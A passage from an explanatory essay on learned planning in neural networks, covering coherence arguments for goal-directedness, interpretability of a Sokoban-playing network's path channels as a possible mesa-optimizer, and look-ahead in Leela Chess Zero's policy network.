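where $u_i$ measures how well the plan serves motivation $i$ and $w_i(s)$ is the strength of that motivation in situation $s$. If the weights are the same everywhere, the sum is a single objective and the talk of separate shards adds little. But suppose a trip to the bin scores 1 for tidiness and a trip to the charger scores 1 for energy. With weights of 3 and 1 in the kitchen and 1 and 3 in the hall, the robot prefers the bin in one room and the charger in the other, even if its battery is equally full in both. Sharing a planner puts the motivations on one scale at each decision,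 but it doesn't keep the exchange rate fixed from one situation to the next.

### Thinking as a choice among existing abilities

The goal-switching agent's rules were assumed, but Hanna and Corrado (2025), in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, show formally how reinforcement learning might produce something similar. They define thinking as taking actions that neither earn reward nor change the outside world, but lead the agent to choose a course of action that earns more reward later.

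Hanna and Corrado start from a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, which has a set of states $\mathcal{S}$, a set of actions $\mathcal{A}$, rules for how actions change states, rewards, and a discount factor $\gamma$ that makes later rewards worth less. They add a set of thought states $\mathcal{T}$ and thought actions $\mathcal{C}$. The policy depends on both the state $s$ and the thought state $\tau$, and at each step the agent takes either an ordinary action or a thought action. A thought action changes $\tau$ but not $s$. Fixing $\tau$ gives an ordinary policy, so the full policy contains one sub-policy for each thought state.

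An optimal policy in this model never takes thought actions, because taking $k$ of them before an ordinary action multiplies the value of everything that follows by $\gamma^k$. The agent would do better to take the same ordinary action immediately, so thinking can only be useful while the policy is imperfect.

To see when it is useful, Hanna and Corrado analyse policy iteration, which alternates between calculating the value of the current policy and switching each choice to the best available option. Let $v_\pi(s,\tau)$ be the value of following policy $\pi$ from state $s$ and thought state $\tau$. A thought action that leads to $\tau'$ is worth $\gamma v_\pi(s,\tau')$. If the policy used to act at $(s,\tau)$ and now switches to thinking, it must be that

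$$v_\pi(s,\tau) < \gamma\, v_\pi(s,\tau') < v_\pi(s,\tau').$$

Suppose the best ordinary action is worth 0.5 and $\gamma$ is 0.9. A thought that leads to a sub-policy worth 0.6 is worth 0.54, so the agent thinks first. If the sub-policy is worth only 0.55, the thought is worth 0.495 and the agent acts at once. In a series of thoughts, each must lead to a better sub-policy than the last, and the agent stops thinking when the next improvement is too small to make up for the delay.

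Their example is a corridor of ten squares with a goal at the right-hand end. The initial policy always walks left in one thought state and always walks right in the other. After one round of policy iteration, an agent that starts in the walk-left state first switches to the other state, then walks to the goal. After four rounds, it walks directly to the goal from nearby squares but still switches first when it is far away. After ten rounds, it no longer switches, because the sub-policy that used to walk left has learned to walk right.

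Hanna and Corrado also trained agents in a five-by-five gridworld with three extra actions, A, B and C, which had no effect on the grid. They first trained a transformer network to imitate a demonstrator that walked to the bottom right corner after an A and to the top left after a B. The demonstrator often changed its letter at random, so the network learned to wander between the corners. They then rewarded the network for a new task, visiting the bottom right corner and then the top left. Agents without the imitation stage never learned the task. The network that could produce letters learned it much faster than an otherwise identical one that couldn't. A trained agent produced A, walked to the bottom right, produced B, and walked to the top left.

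This looks a lot like the goal-switching agent. The letter supplies a goal, and a skill from earlier training carries it out. The agent completes the task reliably, but nothing in the set-up requires it to represent the complete task as an objective or to predict anything. Hanna and Corrado stress that their model of thinking involves no forward prediction or search, unlike the planning that Bush and colleagues found in a Sokoban network. When an agent improves by thinking, it may only have learned which of its habits to trigger. Habits may be easy to trigger. The network without letters learned the task slowly, apparently because two or three moves down were enough to set off its habit of walking to the bottom right.

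The model doesn't rule out thinking producing new abilities. Visiting the two corners in order was new to the agent, though each half was familiar. The inequality also compares sub-policies at only one moment in training, and later training can improve all of them. Because every text a language model might write counts as a possible thought state, it has an enormous number of them, and its existing sub-policies could include many that nobody has seen in use.

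Hanna and Corrado gave 11 language models sums of five four-digit numbers. All 11 were more accurate when the prompt included the intermediate totals, and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct went from 0.9% to 95.2%. This confirms that a better thought state can make a model's answers much better, as the theory requires. But the experimenters supplied correct intermediate totals, which left only the last addition, so the result doesn't show that the models would have found this way of thinking themselves.

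### Whether coherence theorems supply the missing goal

There is an older argument that capable agents will have one stable objective, whatever the structure of their planning. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a penny for each trade up. A trader can lead it round the circle and collect three pennies, and the agent ends with the fruit it started with. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if an agent's choices between gambles satisfy certain axioms, which rule out such circles, then the agent acts as if it maximized the expected value of a utility function $u$. It prefers gamble $L$ to gamble $M$ exactly when

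$$\sum_i p_i\, u(x_i) > \sum_i q_i\, u(x_i),$$

where $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the probabilities of outcome $x_i$ under the two gambles. An advanced agent should avoid throwing away its pennies, so it should have a utility function, and many people have inferred that it will pursue goals.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objects to the last inference. *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, from AI Impacts, summarises his argument that, whatever an agent does, some utility function ranks that exact history of behaviour above all others. Coherence therefore rules out no behaviour, not even behaviour that nobody would call goal-directed. Shah's construction gives the agent 1 point for each action its policy would take given the history so far, and 0 for any other action. It should also give 0 for everything after a departure from the policy, since otherwise the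 agent might depart once to prolong the episode and collect more points. By this standard, a robot that only twitches is a perfect utility maximizer, and so is the door planner as it wanders about the left-hand room.

The theorem seems stronger than this because people usually imagine utilities for states of the world, such as having an apple. Suppose the goal-switching agent will pay to swap a coin for a key when it is near a door, and pay to swap the key back when it is not. A trader could take its money by walking it back and forth. But if "a key near a door" and "a key elsewhere" count as different outcomes, the agent's preferences are consistent and it has paid for what it wanted. The axioms don't determine how finely to divide outcomes.

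Shah claims that some further premise is needed to show that future AI systems will have goals, not that they will lack them. Learned search may provide that premise. He would expect an agent that maximizes an explicitly represented utility function to be goal-directed most of the time, because a function has to be fairly simple to be represented explicitly, whereas the utility function in his construction is as complicated as the policy itself. This argument helps with a planner like the one that seeks coins, but not with one that takes a new goal from a different rule in each context, since every one of those goals can be simple.

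*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts that Shah's argument is technically sound but says it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, also argues against Shah. She describes goal-directed agents as those that consistently do whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. As her title indicates, she argues that there is a pressure toward such behavior. This is a weaker claim than logical entailment, and Shah's construction does not refute it. The pressure could come from training. Most training rewards outcomes, so an agent that goes round in circles gets less reward, and training will tend to change it. An agent could have a utility function that puts infinite value on going round in circles, but it would not do well in training.

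That is a good reason to expect planners to become more coherent in the situations that training covers, but the pressure depends on how often incoherence hurts performance there. If every training level has a locked door, the goal-switching agent's rule about fetching keys never hurts its performance, so training doesn't favor the coin planner. If one level in a hundred has its door missing, the useless trip to the key adds an average of 0.04 steps per level. Training may never remove that trip, particularly if the rule that sends the agent to the key is easier to learn than a search over complete routes.

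## How a Sokoban-playing network forms and scores its plans

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player pushes a box by stepping into it, which moves it one square ahead if that square is free. The player can't pull a box or push two at once, so a box in a corner stays there, and the level is lost unless that corner is a target. No known method solves all Sokoban levels efficiently.

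Much of the research on learned planning in Sokoban uses a public collection of levels called Boxoban. Each level has four boxes, four targets and a 10×10 grid with walls around the edge, which leaves an 8×8 playable area. The agent receives 1 point for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off, 10 for finishing the level and −0.1 for every step. If it finishes in 50 steps without pushing a box off a target, it scores 4 + 10 − 5 = 9 points.

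### A network with no search written into it

Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC) in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019) to test whether a general-purpose network could acquire a planner's properties from reward alone. One of these properties is coping easily with new situations, since a planner can work out the values it needs for each arrangement of boxes and walls it faces. On randomly generated levels, the DRC did better than networks with more specialised planning machinery.

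DRC(3,3), the version that researchers have examined most closely, has three layers and runs through them three times before each move, with each run called a tick. Each layer has 32 channels, making 96 in total, and each channel holds one number for every square of the board. Small grids of weights called kernels update these numbers. A kernel computes the new number at a square from the old numbers at that square and its immediate neighbours, using the same calculation across the whole board. The channels carry information from one move to the next. A small conventional network converts the final result into a probability for each move and an estimate of the reward still to come.

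FAR AI's *Pacing Outside the Box* presented an open-source copy of this network as the first clear-cut mesa-optimizer available for study. The researchers trained the copy on 900,000 levels for two billion steps. It has 1.28 million parameters, about 1% as many as the smallest version of GPT-2, which makes it small enough for them to trace much of its behavior to individual weights.

### Extra computation before the first move

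The first sign of planning came from giving the network "thinking steps", in which it sees the opening position several times before it moves. FAR AI recount that Guez and colleagues found the network solved more levels this way. In FAR AI's copy of the network, six thinking steps raised the share of medium-difficulty levels solved from 76.6% to 81.3%, and the share of hard levels from 42.8% to 49.7%.

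These gains alone don't establish that the network plans, since any computation that needs time to settle could benefit from a delay. A much weaker network with one layer and one tick per move also improved, from 28.1% to 33.9% on the medium levels.

Bush and colleagues ran a more informative test on a DRC(3,3) that they had trained separately for 250 million steps. In their levels, one box and target are next to each other at the mouth of a corridor, and another box and target are at the far end. Pushing the first box onto the nearby target earns a point but permanently blocks the corridor. With a corridor two squares long, the agent solved at least half the levels without any thinking steps. To do as well, it needed two thinking steps for corridors of ten squares and three for corridors of fourteen. We would expect this if a plan has to spread from the far end of the corridor to its mouth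 at a limited speed. A heuristic that detected the trap immediately would not need more time for a longer corridor.

The agent also delays without being forced to. Taufeeque and colleagues found in 2024 that it often walks in circles at the start of a level, and that training encourages this because it gives the network more time to compute. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues report in *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans* that half of the circles begin by the fourth step. A four-step loop lowers the score by 0.4 points, while finishing a level adds 10. If we ignore discounting and the rewards for individual boxes, the loop makes up for the lost points if it raises the chance of finishing by four percentage points.

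If persistence is measured by whether each move helps bring a box closer to a target, the pacing counts as a lapse, even though it makes the agent more likely to finish. But the agent may not have weighed whether waiting was worthwhile. Reward could have strengthened a habit of pacing while the plan is incomplete.

### How paths grow, fail and compete

The 2024 study found that the network's activations contain a plan that predicts its actions about 50 steps ahead, and that the plan gets longer and better over the first few steps. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, a FAR AI paper published at a 2026 machine-learning conference, explains how the network builds this plan.

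The network stores its plan in "path channels". A high number at some square in a "box right" channel means that if a box is on that square, the agent will push it right. Each of the four directions has channels like this, and other channels represent the agent's own steps. Some channels cover roughly the next 10 steps, and others cover steps 10 to 50. With both, the plan can take a box through the same square twice, in different directions.

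The network plans forward from each box and backward from each target. Kernels that take the board as input detect the boxes and targets and mark the first squares of possible paths. A second set of kernels extends these paths one square at a time. The strongest continue a path in the same direction, while weaker ones make it turn by copying a mark into the channel for another direction. Paths therefore tend to run straight until something stops them. Because these kernels encode where a box ends up after a push, the researchers regard them as part of a learned transition model.

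Obstacles put negative numbers into the path channels. The kernels that extend a path also carry these negative numbers back along it, so a path that runs into a wall weakens from the far end. At each square, the channels for different directions suppress each other through a winner-takes-all mechanism until only the direction with the highest number remains.

The network then turns the winning path into a move. To push a box down, the agent must stand above it, so the agent's channels copy the box's path shifted by one square. They also extend a path from the agent to the box. Other channels pick out the direction at the agent's current square, and the final part of the network converts it into the next move. After the agent moves, its new position on the board erases the step it just completed.

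### A worked example

The walled room below has one box and one target. The arrows show the plan a network of this kind should form.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | agent | | | | |
| Row 2 | | box ↓ | | | |
| Row 3 | | ↓ | wall | wall | wall |
| Row 4 | | → | → | → | target |

If we ignore pushes to the left and up, two paths start at the box, one going right along row 2 and the other going down column 2. A third path grows backward from the target along row 4. To use invented values, suppose the number for "right" at the box's square is 0.6 and the number for "down" is 0.5. At first "right" has the higher number and begins to suppress "down".

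However, the path along row 2 soon reaches the outer wall, and the walls in row 3 prevent it from turning down. Negative numbers travel back along the path to the box and reduce "right" to, say, 0.2. "Down" now has the higher value and suppresses "right". In column 2 of row 4, its path meets the one from the target, which completes a plan of two pushes down and three pushes right. The agent steps onto the square above the box, pushes twice, walks round to the left of the box and pushes three more times. This takes eight steps and earns 10.2 points.

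A connected line of arrows is not always a usable plan. If there were also a wall in the bottom left corner, the agent could not get behind the box to push it right, although the same arrows would still lead from the box to the target. Bush and colleagues saw their network correct such mistakes. In one level, it first planned to push a box up through a corridor, but the agent could not get underneath the box. Over the next few steps, the network changed the plan to a longer route that avoided the corridor. This is some of their best evidence that the network evaluates its plans.

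To test the pruning of blocked paths directly, the FAR AI team changed the negative numbers at a wall in a 20×20 level to positive ones, and the network planned a route through the wall. They made the same change in 512 levels at moments when a path was about to weaken next to a negative number. This kept the path from weakening in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels, but only 48.9% in the short-term ones. Negative numbers in the short-term channels also have other uses, such as suppressing rival directions, which may explain the difference.

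The researchers also built a level with two equally good routes. Both appeared in the path channels, and within two steps the slightly stronger one suppressed the other. When the researchers removed the kernels that link the two directions, both routes remained. It is therefore reasonable to call this process search, though most of the competition is between directions at a single square rather than between complete solutions to the level.

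### Whether the plan controls the moves

Bush and colleagues had already shown that the plan influences behaviour. Their probes used the 32 numbers that one layer holds for a square to predict whether the agent would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. Similar probes predicted where the agent would walk. Both did far better than probes given only the board, so most of the information must come from the network's computation. When the experimenters made the agent stand still for five steps, the predictions became more accurate with roughly each tick, as the plan improved.

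Each probe also supplies a pattern of activation for each label, such as "right" or "never", which can be added to the network's activations to change its plan. Bush and colleagues made 200 levels with a short and a long route for walking to the boxes, and another 200 with a short and a long route for pushing one box to its target. The agent normally takes the short route. The researchers added the "never" pattern along the short route and the pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long one. They counted the intervention as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

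| What they edited | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, patterns from trained probes | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random patterns | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, patterns from trained probes | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random patterns | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Random patterns did surprisingly well in some cases, and their success varied widely between patterns. The first-layer result for boxes is therefore fairly weak, but the third-layer results are hard to explain unless the agent acts on the plan.

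Edits can also improve the agent's play. Without thinking steps, it failed all 200 levels in another set, which had corridors that could be blocked. Bush and colleagues added a pattern representing either the agent stepping into the corridor or the agent pushing the first box aside. With either edit, at a suitable layer and strength, the agent solved levels that had otherwise required extra computation.

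FAR AI's experiments on its own copy of the network support the same conclusion. The team replaced the activations in groups of channels with values cached from a single step, which should remove what those channels had built up earlier. Doing this to the 59 channels involved in planning reduced the solve rate on medium levels by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Because the planning group is larger, the team also tried a random selection of 37 planning channels, and the solve rate still fell by 41.3%.

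The mechanism seems to recur across training runs. The team trained four more networks from different random starting points and found short-term and long-term path channels in all of them, and kernels that extend paths in both directions. Most also showed clear suppression between directions. In the original network, this suppression had formed after 19 million training steps, less than 1% of the total. So in this environment at least, the pressure towards planning begins early in training.

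### What makes one path better than another

The network's representation of the targets is easy to find because several channels have high values on target squares. Switching off one of these channels, which also responds to boxes and the agent's future position, changed what happened in 18 of 20 levels. The network reads the target positions from the board at every step, so it does not need to remember a destination.

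The FAR AI researchers argue that the activations in the path channels represent both a plan and its value. These activations rise when a path connects to a target, fall when it hits an obstacle, and determine which path the network keeps. No separate component takes in a finished plan and returns a score, so the score is harder to locate.

This score differs from the training objective. The agent loses 0.1 points for each step, so it should prefer short routes, and it usually takes them. But the researchers found that the path channels don't represent the length of a route. The agent usually takes the shorter path because paths grow one square at a time and the shorter one reaches the target first.

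They confirmed this with a level in which a box could reach its target by a route of 7 squares or one of 13. They started the network with all but the last two squares of each route already drawn in. The network completed both routes, but the longer one had higher activation when it reached the target, and it suppressed the shorter one. When they instead left three squares off the long route and two off the short one, the network chose the short one. The network therefore seems to select whichever valid path it completes first, with the strength of the activations deciding close cases. In ordinary levels, this is nearly the same as selecting the shortest path.

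The agent's tendency to save steps in ordinary levels comes from the speed of its planning, not from the standard it uses to judge plans. An observer who watched it in those levels would conclude that it wants to save steps. That conclusion would predict its behaviour well but misidentify the source of the preference. The mismatch does little harm here, since the agent still gets the box to the target, but it shows that researchers can't infer a planner's internal objective from its choices, even when they know its training reward exactly.

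Bush and colleagues describe the goal of their network's search as finding feasible routes from boxes to targets. To test this, they removed the agent from the board, so that nothing could push the boxes. The network still formed plans that connected boxes to targets, although in some levels these plans vanished many steps later. This supports their description of the goal. It also suggests that the presence of boxes and targets is enough to trigger planning, whether or not a plan could achieve anything, whereas an agent that planned only to change the world would have no reason to plan in these levels.

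Whether this network is a mesa-optimizer depends largely on what counts as an explicit objective. In the slides for their conference talk, Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that it is a "concrete example", although on the same slide they call its score only "sort of a value function". In one version of the full paper, they claim without qualification to have found a mesa-optimizer and identify the path channels as its learned value function. The competition between paths roughly fits the definition of search, but a mesa-optimizer must also represent its objective explicitly. The network represents where the targets are and how well each path is doing, but the rule that boxes belong on targets is present only in the way its kernels make paths grow. Someone who counts that as an explicit objective should call the network a mesa-optimizer, though the objective is then much harder to separate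 from the search than in a chess engine with an evaluation function.

### One score for the board or one for each path

A Sokoban level is solved only when every box is on a target, so the best route for one box can depend on what happens to the others. A planner with a single objective for the whole board could compare complete solutions, but one that scored each box's route separately would need some other way to make the routes compatible.

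An earlier abstract of the FAR AI researchers' paper, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, stated that the network considers each box separately and that each layer has its own value function. The published abstract makes neither claim and doesn't mention a value function at all. It describes the stored moves, part of a transition model and the pruning of blocked paths. The change isn't a retraction, and in an appendix the researchers still list a value function among the components of search that they match to parts of the network. In the mechanism they describe, though, the decisive competition takes place square by square.

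The network produces one number for the whole board, its estimate of the reward to come. The training algorithm uses this estimate to determine which actions turned out better than expected. The researchers suspect that the network calculates it by counting the active squares in the path channels. If so, the estimate summarizes the plan. They don't describe the network comparing these estimates to choose between plans.

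Even so, the parts of the plan influence each other. Bush and colleagues show several levels in which the network first plans to push two boxes to the same target, then sends one elsewhere. In one level, the upper box could only reach the target on the left, and after four or five ticks the network had redirected the lower box. The experiments with blockable corridors suggest something similar. When the experimenters edited the second layer so that the plan took the agent into the corridor, the agent often moved the box out of the way, although they had not edited the box's route.

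These examples show coordination, but the network could produce it without scoring the whole board. If a path weakens when its target is occupied or contested, the network will drop one box's path in favor of another's without comparing complete solutions. A better test would be a level with two workable solutions of very different lengths. Suppose box A needs 3 pushes to reach the north target and 4 to reach the south target, while box B needs 4 and 12. If each path grows separately, A's path to the north target will probably connect first, leaving B with the south target, for a total of 15 pushes. Sending A south and B north would take only 8. If a network consistently found the shorter solution in levels like this, that would be hard to explain by competition between individual paths alone.

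Other observations also suggest that the network doesn't compute a precise score for the whole board. The FAR AI team says it can't explain how the network decides when to switch from one box to another, which it sometimes does in the middle of a route to save walking. The team also found that moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, can change which plan the network chooses in ways that don't correspond to the best solution. The network's preferences between routes are somewhat erratic by the standard of choice consistency, but its preference for boxes on targets looks stable.

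This case is difficult for both sides of the debate about planning and coherence, because local decisions with no common score can add up to behaviour that reliably serves one outcome, at least when every decision favours the same kind of outcome. Sokoban makes this easy. All boxes are alike and any box can go on any target, so the network never has to weigh one kind of achievement against another.

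### Levels unlike those in training

Bush and colleagues tested their network on several kinds of level that were new to it. It formed sensible plans in levels with five or six boxes and targets, as expected if the network extends paths from every box and target by the same rules. They also added a wall across a planned route after the agent had started. In their examples, the plan changed over the next few steps to take the box to the target by another route. This is consequential generalization, though the new route uses familiar pushes on a familiar kind of board.

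Removing a wall had less consistent effects. In three of their five examples, the network switched to the new, shorter route, but in the other two it kept the old plan. They conjecture that the network treats some routes as complete and stops looking for better ones. The old route would still get the box to its target, but keeping it shows that the agent persists partly with the plan itself, as distinct from the outcome the plan is for.

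The last part of the network accepts only a 10×10 board, so to test larger boards, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced it with a simple probe that reads the next move from the activations. The probe's move matched the network's own choice 77.9% of the time. With this replacement, the network could solve levels with two to three times the area of those in training, but it failed on some simple levels. It solved a zig-zag corridor only on boards up to 15×15, and it solved a level requiring backtracking at 20×20 but not at 30×30 or 40×40.

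The later analysis explains these failures. Activation fades as a path grows, and on the 40×40 board the plan died out after 10 to 15 squares. The network had trained only on small boards, which did not require longer paths. The researchers multiplied the weights of the kernels that maintain the plan by 1.2, and the network then solved the backtracking level at 40×40 and zig-zag levels up to 25×25. With a factor of 1.4, the plan on the 40×40 board got stuck in a loop and could not backtrack, while activations elsewhere changed chaotically.

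On the large boards, the network could no longer plan far enough, but its goal did not change. When the researchers strengthened the signal, it went back to putting boxes on targets. These are therefore failures of competence, not goal misgeneralization. They also show how limited the planning ability is. The network's transition model consists of kernels that move a mark from one square of a grid to the next, and it plans from boxes to targets because other kernels detect those objects. These kernels would not help the agent with a task that it couldn't lay out on such a grid.

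The evidence is weaker for other architectures and games. Bush and colleagues trained a ResNet, a standard network without the DRC's recurrent memory, on Sokoban and found signs of planning. They also report preliminary results from a DRC that plays a small version of Pac-Man. They regard it as an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. The FAR AI team warns that networks with other architectures, or trained on other games, may learn quite different algorithms.

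### Changing the destination

None of the interventions above changed what the network aims at. Bush and colleagues made the agent take a longer route, but to the same boxes and targets. The FAR AI team made it take a different next step, plan through a wall and extend paths further. These experiments show that the plan is real and that researchers can control it, but not whether the network contains a goal that someone could replace while the rest of the planner keeps working.

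A direct test would be to edit the channels that represent targets so that they mark an empty square as a target and leave a real target unmarked. The experimenters would have to repeat the edit at every tick, because the network keeps reading the real board. If paths then grew from the false target, and the agent pushed a box there and left it, the destination would be an input to the planner, as in the general-purpose search that Wentworth describes. If the agent pushed the box there and then moved it away, some other part of the network would still be using the real target.

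Even a successful test of this kind would only change which squares count as targets. To make the agent gather all the boxes in the middle of the room, or keep them off the targets, researchers would probably have to change the kernels' weights, which would mean rebuilding part of the planner. The network may have no representation of "boxes on targets" to edit, because the kernels produce that goal by growing paths between boxes and targets.

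## When a chess network finds the right move and plays another

The Sokoban network usually carries out the plan that its activations encode. The network inside Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine, is less dependable. In thousands of puzzles, it ranks the winning move first partway through its computation but then plays a different move.

### Learning from a search without performing it

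Like AlphaZero, Leela combines a neural network with a tree search and plays the move that the search visited most often. The network's policy gives a probability for each legal move, and a second output estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. To study what the network itself has learned, researchers switch off the search and take the policy's most probable move, which the network computes in a single pass through its 15 layers.

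The search still shapes the network through training. If $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the search visited move $a$ in position $s$, training minimises

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_a \frac{N(s,a)}{\sum_b N(s,b)} \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s).$$

This loss is lowest when the network's probabilities equal the shares of visits. For example, if the search spends 930 of 1,000 visits on a queen sacrifice, the network should give that move 93%. The value estimate is trained to predict the result of the game. Like any network that imitates a search, this network could match the visit counts by looking ahead or by recognising patterns on the board.

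### Signs of look-ahead

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) found that the network looks ahead in some positions. One of the paper's puzzles is a mate in two. White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White mates by moving a rook to h4. Giving up the knight looks like a blunder to anyone who hasn't considered the rook move.

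They started with 900,000 puzzles from the chess site Lichess and dropped the ones that the full network failed to solve. They also dropped the ones that a weaker version of the network could solve, since simple heuristics might be enough for those. This left about 22,500 puzzles.

The network keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could test which squares matter. They made a small change to each position, such as adding a piece, that greatly affected the full network's choice of move but hardly affected the weaker network's. Then they copied one square's activations from the changed position into a run on the original. In the knight puzzle, h4 mattered a lot in the middle layers, although no piece moves there until White's second move.

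The same pattern held across the puzzles. Replacing the activations at the destination of the player's second move, at layer 10, reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The most important other square in each puzzle, excluding the first move's destination and the changed square, had an average effect of only 0.55.

Jenner and colleagues also found components that carry this information between squares. An attention head copies information from some squares to others, and one head, L12H12, often copies it from the destination of the second move to the destination of the first. Cutting that connection reduced the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Cutting the head's other 4,095 connections all at once had a much smaller effect.

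Other heads link squares that are a knight's, bishop's or rook's move apart. If the player's second move is a rook move, the rook heads could compute what the rook would attack from its new square. In puzzles with longer solutions, the researchers blocked information leaving that square in the heads for the relevant piece. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. This is some evidence that the network both represents a future move and evaluates its consequences.

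Finally, Jenner and colleagues trained a probe to read the best move two turns ahead, counting each side's turn separately. It identified that move's destination with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for probes on an untrained copy of the network. The accuracy is high partly because they chose puzzles that the network solves and that have one clearly best line of play. The experiments followed only that line, so they don't show whether the network compares several lines, as a search would.

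*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) examines how far ahead a chess network looks and whether it considers alternative lines. The network represents information about the player's third move and, much more weakly, the fourth, which is the seventh turn counting both sides. Cruz also collected 609 puzzles with two roughly equally good lines, where the network split its probability about evenly between them. Disrupting the player's second move in one line often raised the probability of the first move in the other, as we would expect if the network weighs the two lines against each other.

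But the mechanism depends heavily on the type of position. L12H12 matters most when the line ends in checkmate and when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved. Another head in the same layer is more active in positions without a checkmate. L12H12 also responds to the same pattern of captures later in a line, so it seems to implement a fairly general routine. Cruz concedes, though, that these experiments can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching. In the same experiments, L12H12 passed information back along the best line even in puzzles where the network chose a different move, which may point to a further problem.

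### Reading a move from every layer

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) examined such cases directly in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, which they have since revised. They used a version of the logit lens, which shows what a network would output if its computation ended early. They switched off the contributions of all layers after a given one and passed the result to the part of the network that produces move probabilities.

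The intermediate policies play recognisable chess. In a tournament between them, the policy read from the earliest layer, layer 0, had an Elo rating of 609. Ratings rose to 1,117 at layer 11, 1,670 at layer 13 and 2,268 for the full network, so the last few layers add a lot to its strength.

The researchers then looked for "forgotten puzzles", in which the correct move is the top choice at some intermediate layer but not in the output. They applied almost the same filters as Jenner and colleagues. They also required the network to assign more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves when it reached those positions, which makes it less likely that the network gets the first move wrong simply because it cannot follow the rest of the line. This left 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 in the corresponding set where the network outputs the correct first move.

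The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles. The correct first move is usually a check or a capture, but in 68.3% of cases the network plays a quiet move instead. Nearly half of the solutions end in checkmate, and about half of those are mates in two.

The network seems to look ahead in these puzzles much as it does in the ones it solves. As before, the destination of the player's second move is unusually important in the middle and late layers, and L12H12 carries information from it. A probe could identify the second move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on the solved puzzles. The interventions had somewhat smaller effects, partly because the network gave the correct move a lower probability to begin with.

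### A mate in two, layer by layer

In one forgotten puzzle, Black's queen can capture on f1 with check and force mate on the next move. The table gives the probability of each of four queen moves at different depths.

| Layer | Takes f1, check (correct) | Takes h2, check | Retreats to c8 | Retreats to d7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.7% | 23.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 5 | 66.5% | 23.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
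| 10 | 59.3% | 25.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| 12 | 88.3% | 3.3% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| 13 | 30.6% | 3.1% | 2.4% | 7.4% |
| Output | 5.8% | 0.2% | 37.0% | 24.7% |

The correct move already has the highest probability at layer 0, well before the layers where look-ahead has its main effects. At layer 0, the policy gives almost all its probability to captures by the queen, and one of them happens to be correct. Finding the correct move at an early layer is therefore poor evidence that the network has looked ahead.

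Layer 12 gives stronger evidence. There the probability of the correct capture rises to 88.3%, while that of the capture on h2, which looks just as aggressive, drops to 3.3%. When Sandmann and colleagues cut the connection that L12H12, a head in this layer, makes between the destinations of Black's two moves, the probability of the correct move in the output fell from 5.8% to 1.0%. Look-ahead was still supporting the right move, but the last two layers favoured a retreat strongly enough to outweigh it.

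It is harder to say how often look-ahead produced the intermediate solution across all the forgotten puzzles. The researchers tested 2,068 puzzles in which look-ahead was detectable and the correct move still ranked first at layer 13. Cutting the L12H12 connection removed the move from first place in 29.9% of them, and also cutting the matching connection in a layer 13 head raised this to 44.4%. Cutting each head's most active other connection instead displaced the move much less often. These figures are lower bounds, because information can take other routes through the network. Even so, a bias toward checks and captures could have found the solution in many puzzles, with look-ahead adding little.

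### What the network's value estimate measures

The network also estimates the chance of winning from a position, and these estimates seem to conflict with its choice of move. In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, the estimate is higher for the position after the correct move than for the position after the move it plays.

In one puzzle, White can sacrifice a rook on g7 to win Black's queen. The network assigns a probability of 31.6% to the sacrifice and 53.0% to a quiet king move. When run on the position after each move, the network estimates that White has a 99.5% chance of winning after the sacrifice and a 91.1% chance of losing after the king move.

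But these estimates come from separate runs. When the network chooses its move, its only input is the original position, where it estimates a 20.0% chance of winning. Across the forgotten puzzles, its estimated chance of winning averages 21.6% in the original position and 75.6% after the correct move. Its policy and its value estimate both miss the win in the position where it has to choose, so the network isn't recognising the win and then rejecting it.

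The low estimate makes sense given what the value output learns to predict. For a player that follows policy $\pi$, the value of a position is the average value of the positions that its moves lead to, weighted by how likely it is to play them:

$$V^\pi(s) = \sum_m \pi(m \mid s)\, V^\pi(s_m),$$

where $s_m$ is the position after move $m$, and all values are from the same player's point of view. When Sandmann and colleagues calculated the right-hand side for the forgotten puzzles, they got a 23.0% chance of winning, close to the network's direct estimate of 21.6%. More than half of that came from the correct move.

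The value output therefore roughly forecasts how well the network will do, given the moves it tends to play. It isn't used to choose between moves unless something else tries them and compares the results. So a chess network can represent the winning line and accurately score the position it leads to, without using that score to pick the line.

### Steering against safe play

To find out what overrides the solutions, Sandmann and colleagues measured which features of a position each layer's policy tends to increase. They took the features from the formulas that an older version of the Stockfish engine used to evaluate positions. For a feature $c$, such as the safety of one's own king, the preference at layer $\ell$ is the expected change in $c$ from one move:

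$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,[c(s_m) - c(s)].$$

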